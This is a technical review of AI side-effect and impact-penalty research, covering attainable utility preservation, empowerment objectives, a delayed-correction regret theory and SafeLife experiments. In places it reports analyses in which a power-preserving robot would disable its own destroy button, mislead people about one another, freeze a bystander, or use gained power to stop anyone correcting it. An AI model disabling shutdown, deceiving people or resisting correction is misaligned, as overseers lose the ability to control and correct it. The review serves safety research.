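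Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, 78% of whom preferred the new assistant to an untrained version of the same model. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's. The untrained version made 60% more suggestions, and they were nearly twice as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. The training signal was only a rough proxy for empowerment, and the study included no other people whom the assistant could have harmed.

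Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added that other person. They generated 400 small gridworlds with a user, a bystander, and an assistant that can move boxes. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant acting at random. The researchers compared an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and helps with it:

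| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, maximizing user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because the bystander's movements interfered with its predictions. The other assistant already assumed, when estimating empowerment, that everyone else moves at random. The percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere, since the program that generated the layouts was designed to start the user in places where boxes could trap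 them.

An obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, though someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. Yang and colleagues tried the sum in 106 other layouts where helping the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

### Power for everyone

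Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build that decision into a formula. It develops a proposal from their earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They first measure how well each person h could attain a wide range of possible goals:

I_h = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

C_g is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g, given how people actually behave, mistakes included. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and the preferred value is 2. A person who can be certain of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum with ζ = 2 is 4 × 0.25 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the person has no power by this measure.

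The next formula combines everyone's power in a way that favors those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

When ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is about −0.09, even though their combined number of bits is the same. Higher values of ξ give more protection to the person with the least power. At ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one drops to zero, no increase in the other three people's power can make up for the loss. Other formulas combine these totals over time and over uncertain outcomes. The robot then favors actions that raise the result, but it doesn't always choose the action with the highest one.

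Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in a few simple situations, but report no experiments. For example, it would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If a person makes mistakes 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 when the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 when it asks once, with no further gain from asking twice.

The robot would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or they depended heavily on its help. Less reassuringly, it would in most cases disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to discourage this behavior. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another's behavior when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. They leave open whether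 such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as measured by the formula.

### What the designer has to supply

The methods differ in how much someone has to specify before the agent starts, and in whose abilities they protect. The last column applies each to the storeroom, assuming a reasonable weight:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Whose abilities count | Storeroom door |
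|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with random rewards | A description of states and a no-op | The agent's | Locked |
| Relative reachability | A description of states and a baseline | The agent's | Open |
| Future tasks | The same, plus the probability of each later task | The agent's | Open |
| Other agents' returns | Likely value functions for the others, and a weight for each | Those agents' | Open if the staff's values include the medicine |
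| One user's empowerment | The user's possible actions, and a model or record of their behavior | The user's | Open if the user needs to go in |
| Everyone's power | A model of the world, people's possible goals and how they pursue them | Everyone in the model | Open if the staff are in the model |

Relative reachability and future tasks keep the door open without any information about the staff, but only because the robot's own list of states includes the door. If the robot could still open it with a tool that the staff don't have, both methods would register little loss, even though the staff would be locked out. The methods that measure people's abilities would detect this if the designer had described those people correctly. They would protect a night nurse whom the designer forgot to include no better than the first two methods do. Under the method that maximizes one user's empowerment,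 the nurse could even be worse off, because the robot would have a reason to trade the nurse's access for the user's convenience.

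## Long-run regret when the true objective is revealed later

Turner and colleagues introduced AUP in 2019 hoping it would keep regret low over a repeated game in which the designer keeps correcting the reward, but their argument was informal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) formulates a simplified version of that game mathematically and solves it. The solution gives a precise reason for an agent to stay able to pursue many goals. It does not show that AUP is the right way to do so, and on one point the solution is to do the opposite of what AUP does.

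### The delayed specification game

The game has two players, a human who knows the true reward function and an agent that does not. Both can see the state of the world and know the probability distribution D from which the true reward function came. At a random time T, the human reveals the whole function in a single message. Until then the human does nothing, and the agent has no other way to learn about the true reward.

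Once the agent knows the true reward, it follows an optimal policy for it. The question is how it should act before that. Similarly, a taxi driver without a passenger doesn't know the next destination, but can wait somewhere within easy reach of many likely customers.

The agent's score is its expected discounted true reward over the whole game, before and after the revelation. A policy that maximizes this score also minimizes expected regret, because the most the agent could have collected doesn't depend on its policy.

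The game is simpler than the informal one in two ways. The agent gets only one correction, which is complete and free of mistakes. That correction arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent can't avoid it by hiding from its designer or get it sooner by asking.

### Reward now and ability later

The first theorem splits the score into two parts, and the derivation takes three steps.

1. Suppose the true reward is R and the human reveals it at step t. Before then the agent collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁). From then on it acts optimally for R, which is worth γᵗ · V_R(sₜ).
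2. Now average over the possible true rewards. The agent's early behavior can't depend on R, so each early reward averages to R̄(sᵢ), the mean reward that D gives to that state. The later part averages to V_D(sₜ), the mean optimal value of the state the agent has reached.
3. Finally, average over the possible revelation times and over any chance events in the world.

The result is

Score = E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹R̄(s_T₋₁) + γᵀ · V_D(s_T)]

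The two averages differ because the robot must follow a single policy for every possible reward before the revelation, but can follow the best policy for the true reward afterwards. Suppose the widget robot is at the press, the discount factor is 0.9, and its designer is equally likely to want only plain widgets or only painted ones. If the robot never finds out which, its expected total is 5 whatever it makes. If it finds out immediately, it can collect 10 in either case, provided the painting machine still works. If the machine is broken, its expected total is still 5 even if it finds out. Keeping the machine working therefore raises the expected total only if the robot will learn which widgets the designer wants.

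Turner and colleagues express the later part through a quantity they call power:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

The formula averages over rewards drawn from D. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change what it earns there. The factor in front puts power on a scale from 0 to 1 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The robot at the press has a power of 1 when the machine is working and 0.5 when it is broken.

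If every state has the same mean reward, as with the random numbers AUP uses, the agent should care only about how much power it has when the true objective is revealed. It should maximize only mean reward if every state has the same power.

### A constant chance of correction

The second theorem assumes that the human reveals the true reward with the same probability p at every step, so the average wait is 1/p steps. Turner and colleagues justify this assumption for a designer who knows only the average wait, because it adds the least further information. The constant probability also makes the time already spent waiting irrelevant, so the best action depends only on the present state.

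When the agent arrives in a new state s, one of two things happens. With probability p the human reveals the reward, and the rest of the game is worth V_D(s) on average. With probability 1 − p nothing happens, so the agent collects an average of R̄(s) and moves on. The agent can therefore act as if it were in an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V_D(s)

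and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The discount factor is lower because the early period may end at any step. This makes the game much easier to solve, since decision problems with hidden information are intractable in general, while ordinary ones have efficient algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues' future task method is approximately the case in which every possible true reward is for being in one particular state.

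The widget robot shows how the timing matters. It is at the door again, unsure whether its designer wants plain or painted widgets. If it shoves the painting machine over, it collects 9 if the designer wants plain widgets and 0 if the designer wants painted ones. If it walks round the machine and starts on plain widgets, it collects 8.1 if the designer wants plain ones. If the designer wants painted ones, it earns nothing until the designer tells it to switch.

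| Chance of revelation at each step | Average wait in steps | Regret after walking round, if the designer wants painted widgets | Walking round is better if the chance of "painted" exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.45 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.28 | 52% |

If the designer wants painted widgets, shoving the machine over and breaking it has a regret of 8.1 in every row. Walking round the machine avoids nearly all of that regret when the correction comes quickly, but only about a tenth of it when the correction takes 100 steps. With that long a delay, the robot should shove the machine over even if it thinks the designer is equally likely to want either kind of widget.

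### A mistaken limit

The reward R′ can be rewritten to look like AUP. Dividing it by 1 − p does not change which policy is best. Neither does subtracting something the agent can't influence, such as the mean optimal value it would have had by now if it had done nothing from the start. This gives

R_M(s) = R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) · [V_D(s∅) − V_D(s)]

where s∅ is the state that doing nothing would have produced. (If that state is uncertain, the formula averages over the possibilities.) The expression p/(1 − p), the odds that the revelation comes at a given step, takes the place of AUP's penalty weight λ. If p is 0.1, the weight is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If p is 0.5, the weight is 1.

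Suppose γ is 0.996 and an action permanently lowers mean optimal value by 5, out of a possible 250. The penalty at each later step is 0.56 when p is 0.1 and 5 when p is 0.5. The last column of the table is the sum of these penalties over all later steps, discounted using the reduced discount factor.

| p | Average wait in steps | Penalty weight | Discount factor | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
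| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.498 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.896 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.986 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 1.0 |

The weight p/(1 − p) falls to 0 as p does, and grows without limit only as p approaches 1, when the revelation will almost certainly come at the next step. Turner's dissertation, which includes a version of the paper as a chapter, mistakenly says that the weight grows without limit as p falls to 0, and so concludes that AUP becomes more conservative when the designer expects to correct the agent later.

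The conclusion about late correction therefore has to be reversed. The later the agent expects the correction, the less conservative it should be. A lower p also raises the discount factor, so the agent looks further ahead, but the last column shows that this doesn't make up for the smaller weight. The dissertation's own comment on the first theorem agrees with the corrected limit, stating that as the expected wait grows towards infinity, the agent can't do better than maximize mean reward. A version of the 2022 paper has the same formula and comment, but not the mistaken passage.

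Whether the true objective is revealed too late depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.996, about half of the game's discounted value lies after the revelation if the average wait is 250 steps, but only a fifth does if it is 1,000 steps.

Under the corrected formula, a designer who seldom checks on an agent would give it a weak penalty, even though an agent with a flawed reward can do the most damage when nobody is checking. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that R̄ is the true average over all the rewards the designer might want. If some of those rewards assign a very low value to poisoned rivers, R̄ already discourages poisoning rivers. AUP uses the primary reward in place of R̄, and the primary reward may not depend on rivers at all.

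The formula also changes what the penalty weight λ means. In 2019 Turner and colleagues said that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the primary reward might be. In the delayed specification game, the distribution D represents that belief, and λ depends only on when the correction will come.

### Where AUP departs from the theory

The theorems prove which early policy is best in this game. AUP is only hoped to approximate that policy, and Turner and colleagues state that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution.

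R_M differs from AUP most clearly in having no absolute value. It rewards a gain in average ability as much as it penalizes an equal loss, so the robot would earn a bonus for collecting tools or copying keys, while AUP would penalize it. In the game, extra power does no harm because the human's message always gets through. In a real factory, a robot might use that power to stop anyone from correcting it, as Turner and colleagues warn. AUP's penalty on gains is meant to protect against this danger, but the game leaves it out, so the theorems can't show whether the penalty is worth having.

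*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) considers an agent that is uncertain about its reward and can gather information about it. The paper argues that only losses of ability matter. It also objects to putting an impact penalty in the reward, because the agent then avoids any plan that would end in a large impact, when it would do better to start the plan and stop just before the action that destroys an option. For example, a robot clearing out an office could sort the papers into piles and wait for instructions before shredding any.

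The two formulas also use their baselines differently. In R_M, the term for doing nothing is a constant, and any other fixed policy would work equally well, so the theory gives no reason to compare the agent with inaction in particular. In AUP, the baseline affects behavior because the formula takes an absolute value and because the stepwise version of the baseline moves with the agent. Turner and colleagues concede that choosing a baseline and a deviation measure "remains more of an art than a science".

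The distribution D is a problem for both. A designer who can't write down the true reward will also struggle to assign a probability to every reward it might be. Turner and colleagues suspect that methods like AUP produce early policies that work reasonably well for many distributions, but they leave this for others to prove.

### A thousand random objectives

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in this game, using two of the earlier gridworlds, Options and Damage. In Options the agent can wedge a crate in a corner, and in Damage it can bump into a person. They compared an AUP agent with one that follows the optimal policy for the primary reward. Each agent acted for ten steps and then received a perfect correction. Its score was the true reward from those ten steps plus the discounted optimal value of the state it had reached.

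Neither agent had access to the objectives used for scoring. The AUP agent's penalty was averaged over 20 random auxiliary rewards, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.01. The researchers scored both agents on 1,000 new random objectives, on a designed objective that gives 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect, and on the inverse of that designed objective.

| | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
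| Random objectives on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| AUP's mean advantage on random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| AUP's median advantage on random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| AUP's advantage on the designed objective | 472 | 495 |
| AUP's advantage on the inverse objective | −2 | −20 |

A random objective can be worth at most 250, so the mean advantage in Options is about 6% of the maximum. In Damage, AUP did better about half the time, and its mean advantage was positive only because a few gains were large. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the two worlds differ.

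One possible explanation is that the person in Damage never stops moving. An agent with a random objective does best by keeping the world in the state that objective scores highest, which it can't do while the person is moving. Bumping into the person removes this obstacle by making them disappear. The AUP agent can still do that after the correction, so it ends up with similar opportunities to the ordinary agent. In Options, by contrast, the ordinary agent wedges the crate and loses many states for good. If this explanation is right, most random objectives barely depend on whether the person survives, much as they barely depended on the staff's access to medicine in the storeroom.

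The large advantages on the designed objective are unsurprising, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because AUP was built to pass these tests. Their size suggests that the side effect lowers the ordinary agent's reward by 2 at every later step. The inverse objective is more interesting because it rewards the agent for wedging the crate or hitting the person. The AUP agent can still do either once it learns that the designer wants this, so it loses only the reward it missed in the first ten steps. The ordinary agent can't undo its side effect if the designer wanted it avoided.

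This shows the value of delaying an irreversible choice, but not that AUP is the best way to delay it. The researchers did not test an agent that stood still for ten steps, which would presumably have scored nearly as well on both the designed objective and its inverse.

The experiment also gives little evidence about whether the theory's formula is better than AUP's. Without its absolute value, AUP penalizes gains in ability, which is the reverse of R_M, yet it scored exactly the same.

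### What is known about worst-case regret

The delayed specification game concerns expected regret, which depends on having the right distribution D. An appendix to Turner's dissertation looks instead at the worst case over all possible rewards. Doubling a reward function doubles its regret without changing anything about the agent's behavior, so Turner uses proportional regret:

Proportional regret = (best value − value achieved) / (best value − worst value)

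Proportional regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. If an agent can't learn which reward is the true one, and both some reward R and its negative are possible, its worst-case proportional regret is at least ½. This is because reversing the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy's regrets for R and −R always add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. For example, a policy with a regret of 0.3 for R has a regret of 0.7 for −R. This holds for every policy, so no penalty can avoid it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that can't identify a person's reward function from their behavior.

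A better guarantee is possible if the agent is corrected. Suppose that after t steps a supervisor gives the agent an optimal policy for the true reward, and that the agent can then always return to its starting state within k steps. Its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ for any reward function, because it could return to the start and follow the optimal policy from there, losing at most the first t + k steps.

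Late correction weakens this guarantee too: with γ at 0.996 and k at 10, the limit is about 8% if the correction comes after 10 steps, 36% after 100 steps and 98% after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover AUP, which doesn't ensure that the starting state stays within reach. Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic, since a real agent may resist correction or move out of its supervisor's range.

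The guarantee no longer holds if the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start. Suppose it must go left or right and can never come back, and some possible rewards favor left while others favor right. Whichever way it goes, its proportional regret is 1 for some possible reward. This is true even if going right leaves many more options open, so worst-case regret is no lower for the less destructive path. Turner therefore stops using the worst case as a criterion.

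One result in the dissertation does apply directly to AUP's penalty, but it concerns accuracy, not regret. If a designer draws n auxiliary rewards at random, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average penalty differs from its long-run average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 30 rewards, the error is below about 0.25 at least 95% of the time. Keeping it below 0.01 with the same probability takes about 18,400 rewards. These numbers don't depend on how many states the world has, which is encouraging for larger worlds. But on the same scale, locking the storeroom door changed average attainable utility by only 0.005, and measuring such a small change accurately would still not protect the medicine.

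As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved a limit on the true-reward regret of an agent using AUP or a similar penalty. The guarantees in the newer variants cover other quantities. Overman and Bayati limit the average observed harm, and Nayebi limits the probability that an agent violates one of several safety properties. An agent could satisfy either guarantee and still collect far less true reward than it could have.

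Regret guarantees exist for worlds with irreversible mistakes, but they rely on the agent asking for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a problem very like Turner's choice between left and right. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor to demonstrate what to do in the current state. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has met before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones.

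Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about learning, this agent's average regret per step and the rate at which it asks for help both fall towards zero over time. They measure regret against the mentor's performance, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly. The improvement can also be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each state, the upper bound on total regret grows with the number of steps T roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

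The agent in this scheme chooses when to get information and can do so just before an irreversible action. In the delayed specification game, the information arrives at a random time that the agent can't influence, so the agent can only keep its options open until then.

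## Tests in a larger and more chaotic world

The gridworlds of 2019 had only dozens of states. In a larger world, an AUP agent has to estimate its auxiliary Q-values after seeing a tiny share of the states, and the penalty is only as accurate as those estimates. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife, a game whose levels have billions of states and, in some cases, change constantly. Their experiments remain the main test of AUP at scale in reinforcement learning. The penalty reduced side effects by between a quarter and almost three quarters on each of the four tasks, but its auxiliary objective was less random than those in the gridworlds.

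### A game with fragile scenery

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns stay still under these rules, some oscillate, and others grow or collapse in ways that are hard to predict. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk, push crates, and create or destroy cells next to it. The squares around the agent freeze, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close.

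The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue area and 1 for each red cell it removes. Green cells don't affect its reward, but they often sit among the cells that do, and many green patterns are fragile. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a case where the agent places a single cell beside a stable green group. The group falls apart within a few steps, and the level loses four of its seven green cells.

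The side-effect score measures this damage. When an episode ends, Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square is green. They do the same with a copy of the level that has run for just as long without the agent. The score is the least work needed to turn one record into the other. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five. Turner and colleagues describe their version more simply, as a comparison of where the green cells are at the end of the episode with where they would have been without the agent. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds 4 to the score.

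The agent never receives the score. Wainwright and Eckersley say it would be cheating to penalize an agent during training specifically for touching green cells.

A plain penalty on change subtracts a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state. On a building task where nothing moved by itself, a penalty of 1 per cell lowered green damage from 35% of the maximum to 21% and the agent's performance from 48% to 42%. The penalty worked badly in levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. On one such task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow cells from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the level as it had been at the start. Agents with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt for the same reason.

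### A goal learned from the screen

Turner and colleagues could not reuse the random rewards from the gridworlds, which gave every state its own random number. Any one of the billions of states could be the best, so the agent would need an impractical amount of experience to learn the Q-values. They made a simpler auxiliary objective instead, in two stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, spread over its training levels, and saves the screens it sees.
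2. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each screen into a single number and to redraw the screen from that number. The part that does the compressing, the encoder, becomes the auxiliary reward function. The reward for any screen is the number the encoder produces.

A Q-network then learns the values for this reward over a million steps, and stays frozen while a new agent trains on the task. As the agent trains, the penalty weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty for an action that changes the auxiliary Q-value by 10 therefore grows from 0.01 to 1, the same size as the reward for removing a red cell. The gradual rise gives the agent time to learn its task. If the penalty is too large too soon, the agent learns to do nothing, because that avoids the penalty.

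This version has no inaction rollouts, so the Q-network's estimates have to change when a delayed effect begins. They can do so only if similar disturbances led to lasting changes in the auxiliary reward during the network's million steps of training.

### Results on four tasks

Three of the four tasks, append-still-easy, append-still and append-spawn, reward the agent for building cells in blue areas. Nothing moves by itself in append-still-easy. Append-still has more green cells to damage, and append-spawn has spawners. The fourth task, prune-still-easy, rewards the agent for removing red cells.

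The researchers compared AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty. They also trained an agent with the plain penalty on change. Each agent trained for 5 million steps in total, or 6 million on append-still, and AUP's total included the steps used for its auxiliary objective.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward, compared with PPO's | Plain penalty, compared with AUP |
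|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP did best on append-spawn, the task that was hardest for the ordinary agent, PPO. It also finished its episodes there in two thirds of the time PPO took. On append-still, AUP was less successful than PPO and slower, taking about 780 steps per episode compared with PPO's 472.

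The plain penalty protected green cells better than AUP on two tasks. Turner and colleagues note that nothing in those levels changes unless the agent acts, so a penalty on all change is close to a penalty on the hidden score. Spawners remove that advantage, and on append-spawn the agent with the plain penalty wandered erratically. That agent also earned less reward than the AUP agent on every task. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the plain penalty treating all changes alike, whereas AUP barely penalized the agent for moving a crate that it could move back.

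Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact penalty in a chaotic world will either stop the agent from acting or fail to restrain it. AUP's agent avoided both outcomes in append-spawn, where it kept working and did less damage. But chaos in SafeLife is fairly mild, since patterns usually settle down or regrow quickly. The agent also had no detailed model of the future, and Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for agents that predict well.

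### How random was the objective?

The paper's abstract credits AUP's success to preserving value for "a single randomly generated reward function". With the default settings, however, the reward was the encoder's output, and chance entered mainly through the encoder's training, not through a draw from a wide range of possible objectives. An earlier version, described in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, fits the phrase better. Its encoder compressed each screen to 16 numbers, and the reward was a randomly weighted sum of them.

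The researchers trained the encoder on screens from the levels where the agent would later work, without specifying which cells mattered. A single number that helps to redraw a whole screen probably reflects some large difference between screens. If that difference is the number of living cells, for example, destroying a big pattern directly changes the auxiliary reward. This gives the agent far less guidance than a list of things to protect, but the random numbers in the gridworlds had no such connection to what was on the board.

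Nobody has established what the encoder's number represents. In an online discussion of the paper by Turner and colleagues, a reader worried that the encoder would miss small but very important changes, such as the death of one person in a crowded world. Turner did not understand the autoencoder well enough to make a specific prediction, but expected smaller changes in the agent's abilities to be harder to detect.

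Another reader asked whether the encoder or AUP contributed more to the results. A simpler penalty could measure how much the encoder's number changes at the next step, without estimating what the agent could attain. If that protected green cells equally well, the experiments would be evidence for the value of a good summary of the screen, not for preserving attainable utility. The reader suspected that the simpler penalty would fail in SafeLife, where damage unfolds over many steps, but the paper doesn't test it. The researchers did try the primary reward as the auxiliary objective. That agent caused about as much damage as the ordinary one, so not every auxiliary objective reduces damage.

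Turner and colleagues also tested an objective that involved no learning, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in a shrunken image of the screen. On append-spawn, the agent using this random projection had 48% fewer side effects than PPO, compared with 61% fewer for the encoder version, and it earned as much reward as the encoder version. The projection made no difference on prune-still-easy, and the paper describes its effect on the other two tasks as slight. The append-spawn result is less clear than these figures suggest, because the paragraph that reports them also lists the projection among the agents that did "extremely poorly" on that task.

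The random projection's weaker results might come from a weaker penalty. The paper's table of settings lists a λ of 0.001 for the projection, while λ rose to 0.1 for the encoder. But a sum over many pixels could be much larger than the encoder's number, in which case a smaller λ would be appropriate. Running both versions at several values of λ would help to settle this.

### More objectives, worse results

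On append-still-easy, the researchers also tried two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. One worked well, but more than two worked poorly. This surprised them, because in the gridworlds more auxiliary rewards had led to fewer side effects. The correlation hypothesis could explain why one is enough, but not why eight are worse.

The extra objectives may all have been the same objective. The researchers kept the encoder's output at one number while they varied how many auxiliary rewards the agent had. As the paper describes the method, each auxiliary reward was then either that number or a positive multiple of it, so the best policy was the same for every reward. Unless each reward had its own encoder, the agent was averaging several networks' estimates of a single ability. The result would then be little evidence about whether a varied set of objectives helps, and the decline in performance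 would still need explaining.

An encoder that produces more numbers allows different objectives. The researchers tried 4, 16 and 64 numbers, and side effects mostly increased as the encoder produced more. Agents had more trouble learning these richer rewards, so the Q-values in the penalty were presumably less accurate.

### Why AUP sometimes learned faster

Wainwright and Eckersley found that their plain penalty almost always lowered performance, and they described a trade-off between performance and safety. A penalty cannot improve on a policy that is optimal for the primary reward, because that policy already earns as much of it as possible. But a real agent is still learning, and a penalty might help it learn.

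AUP began training on its task only after 1.1 million steps. On append-still-easy, PPO took 2 million steps to reach its final level. AUP matched that level by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps on the task, and had passed it by step 2.8 million. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards behavior useful for its task. Designers normally need to know the task to write such a signal, but nobody designed AUP's auxiliary reward for building patterns.

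One possible explanation is that a careless agent can also wreck its own work. A misplaced cell may set off growth that destroys patterns the agent has built, and the agent loses the points it earned for them. With a penalty on disruptive actions, it would learn to build more carefully. This would fit AUP's higher reward on two of the building tasks, but not its lower reward on append-still. The researchers did not test the shaping hypothesis separately, for instance by removing the penalty partway through training to see whether the advantage lasted.

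### Familiar levels and early mistakes

In the main comparison, the researchers trained each agent on eight randomly generated levels and scored it on those same levels, so an agent could do well by learning where each level's green cells were. A separate experiment on append-still-easy used 8, 16, or 32 training levels, or a new level for every episode. AUP had fewer side effects than PPO in every case, even with its worst encoder setting, so its caution did not depend entirely on familiar levels. But side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, and reward fell when the encoder produced only one number. With 16 numbers, AUP could still reduce side effects substantially without losing reward when every episode used a new level.

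The size of the benefit is uncertain even on one task. On append-still-easy, AUP with its default settings had 27.8% of PPO's side effects in the main comparison but just over half in this second experiment, where it earned 98% of PPO's reward. Turner and colleagues ran their experiments only once, and their data suggest that AUP's performance depends on which levels it trains on. When they extended training to 15 million steps for three runs, side effects fell further on three tasks but rose by 17% on append-spawn.

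The researchers tuned their settings on append-still-easy, where AUP had its best result, then used them unchanged on the other three tasks. This made those three a fairer test than tuning for each one separately would have. A better λ might have improved AUP's weaker results on prune-still-easy and append-still, but it is unclear by how much, and the agent stops moving if λ is too high.

AUP does not prevent damage while the agent is learning. In this design, the agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps and then spends a million more learning to maximize the number the encoder outputs, all without a penalty. A factory robot could hardly be trained this way outside a simulator.

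The four tasks did not include SafeLife's navigation levels, where the agent has to cross fragile green patterns or sturdier yellow ones to reach an exit. These levels are a hard test for any penalty. In Wainwright and Eckersley's experiments, a plain penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels the agent completed from 64% to 6.7%, without reducing damage to green cells. The four tasks also have no off-switch, so they don't test whether AUP's penalty on gains in ability makes an agent accept correction at this scale.

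### Later work in SafeLife

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a rerun of these AUP experiments. Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, announced a public benchmark for comparing methods. Weights & Biases, which hosts the benchmark, reported results for two standard learning algorithms in *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* and listed AUP among the ideas that others could try.

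Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a safety agent only to avoid side effects, then penalized a second agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the first. A safety agent trained on one task could restrain an agent doing another, with results competitive with SafeLife's own penalty on change. They scored their agents on 100 levels outside the training set, a stricter test than Turner and colleagues' main comparison, though they also used those levels to pick the best version of each agent.

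Miret and colleagues trained their safety agent on SafeLife's built-in measure of side effects. Their method needs someone to supply such a measure, while AUP does not. They consider the two methods complementary because theirs can work with any measure of side effects, but they did not compare the two directly.

Training an agent for longer does not seem to remove the need for a penalty. Burden and colleagues trained agents without one for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and scored them on 13,000 episodes of varying difficulty. With more training, the average reward of agents using deep Q-networks, another standard algorithm, rose from 27% to 50% of the maximum, but their side-effect score, where lower is better, went from 0.23 to 0.25. The side-effect score of PPO agents improved from 0.32 to 0.24 by 10 million steps, then stayed there. PPO agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned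 a middling reward. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agents only partly knew what to do in these episodes, and that an agent might therefore need to be more conservative when it is uncertain.

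## How much the auxiliary objectives should count

An AUP agent does nothing if the penalty weight λ is too high, which is why λ rose only gradually in the SafeLife experiments. If λ is zero, AUP is ordinary reward maximization, and the agent does any damage that gains it even a little reward. The designer has to find a value between these extremes without knowing which side effects are possible. The theory of delayed correction gives the formula p/(1 − p) for the weight, but its penalty differs from AUP's.

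In the version of AUP with a scale term, λ is the primary reward an action must earn to offset the penalty for making every auxiliary objective unattainable. At λ = 0.67, the gridworld default, an action that removes a tenth of the agent's total attainable utility must earn at least 0.067 to be worth taking.

### Why the agent never finishes when λ exceeds 1

Turner and colleagues found that their agent never entered the goal square when λ was above 1, regardless of the gridworld or the random objectives. It stayed out because entering the goal ends the episode.

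1. The agent can collect nothing after the episode ends, so the Q-value of entering the goal is zero for every auxiliary objective.
2. The penalty adds up the gaps between these zeros and the no-op's Q-values, so it equals the sum of the no-op's Q-values.
3. The scale term is the same sum, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1.
4. Entering the goal earns a primary reward of 1, so its AUP reward is 1 − λ.

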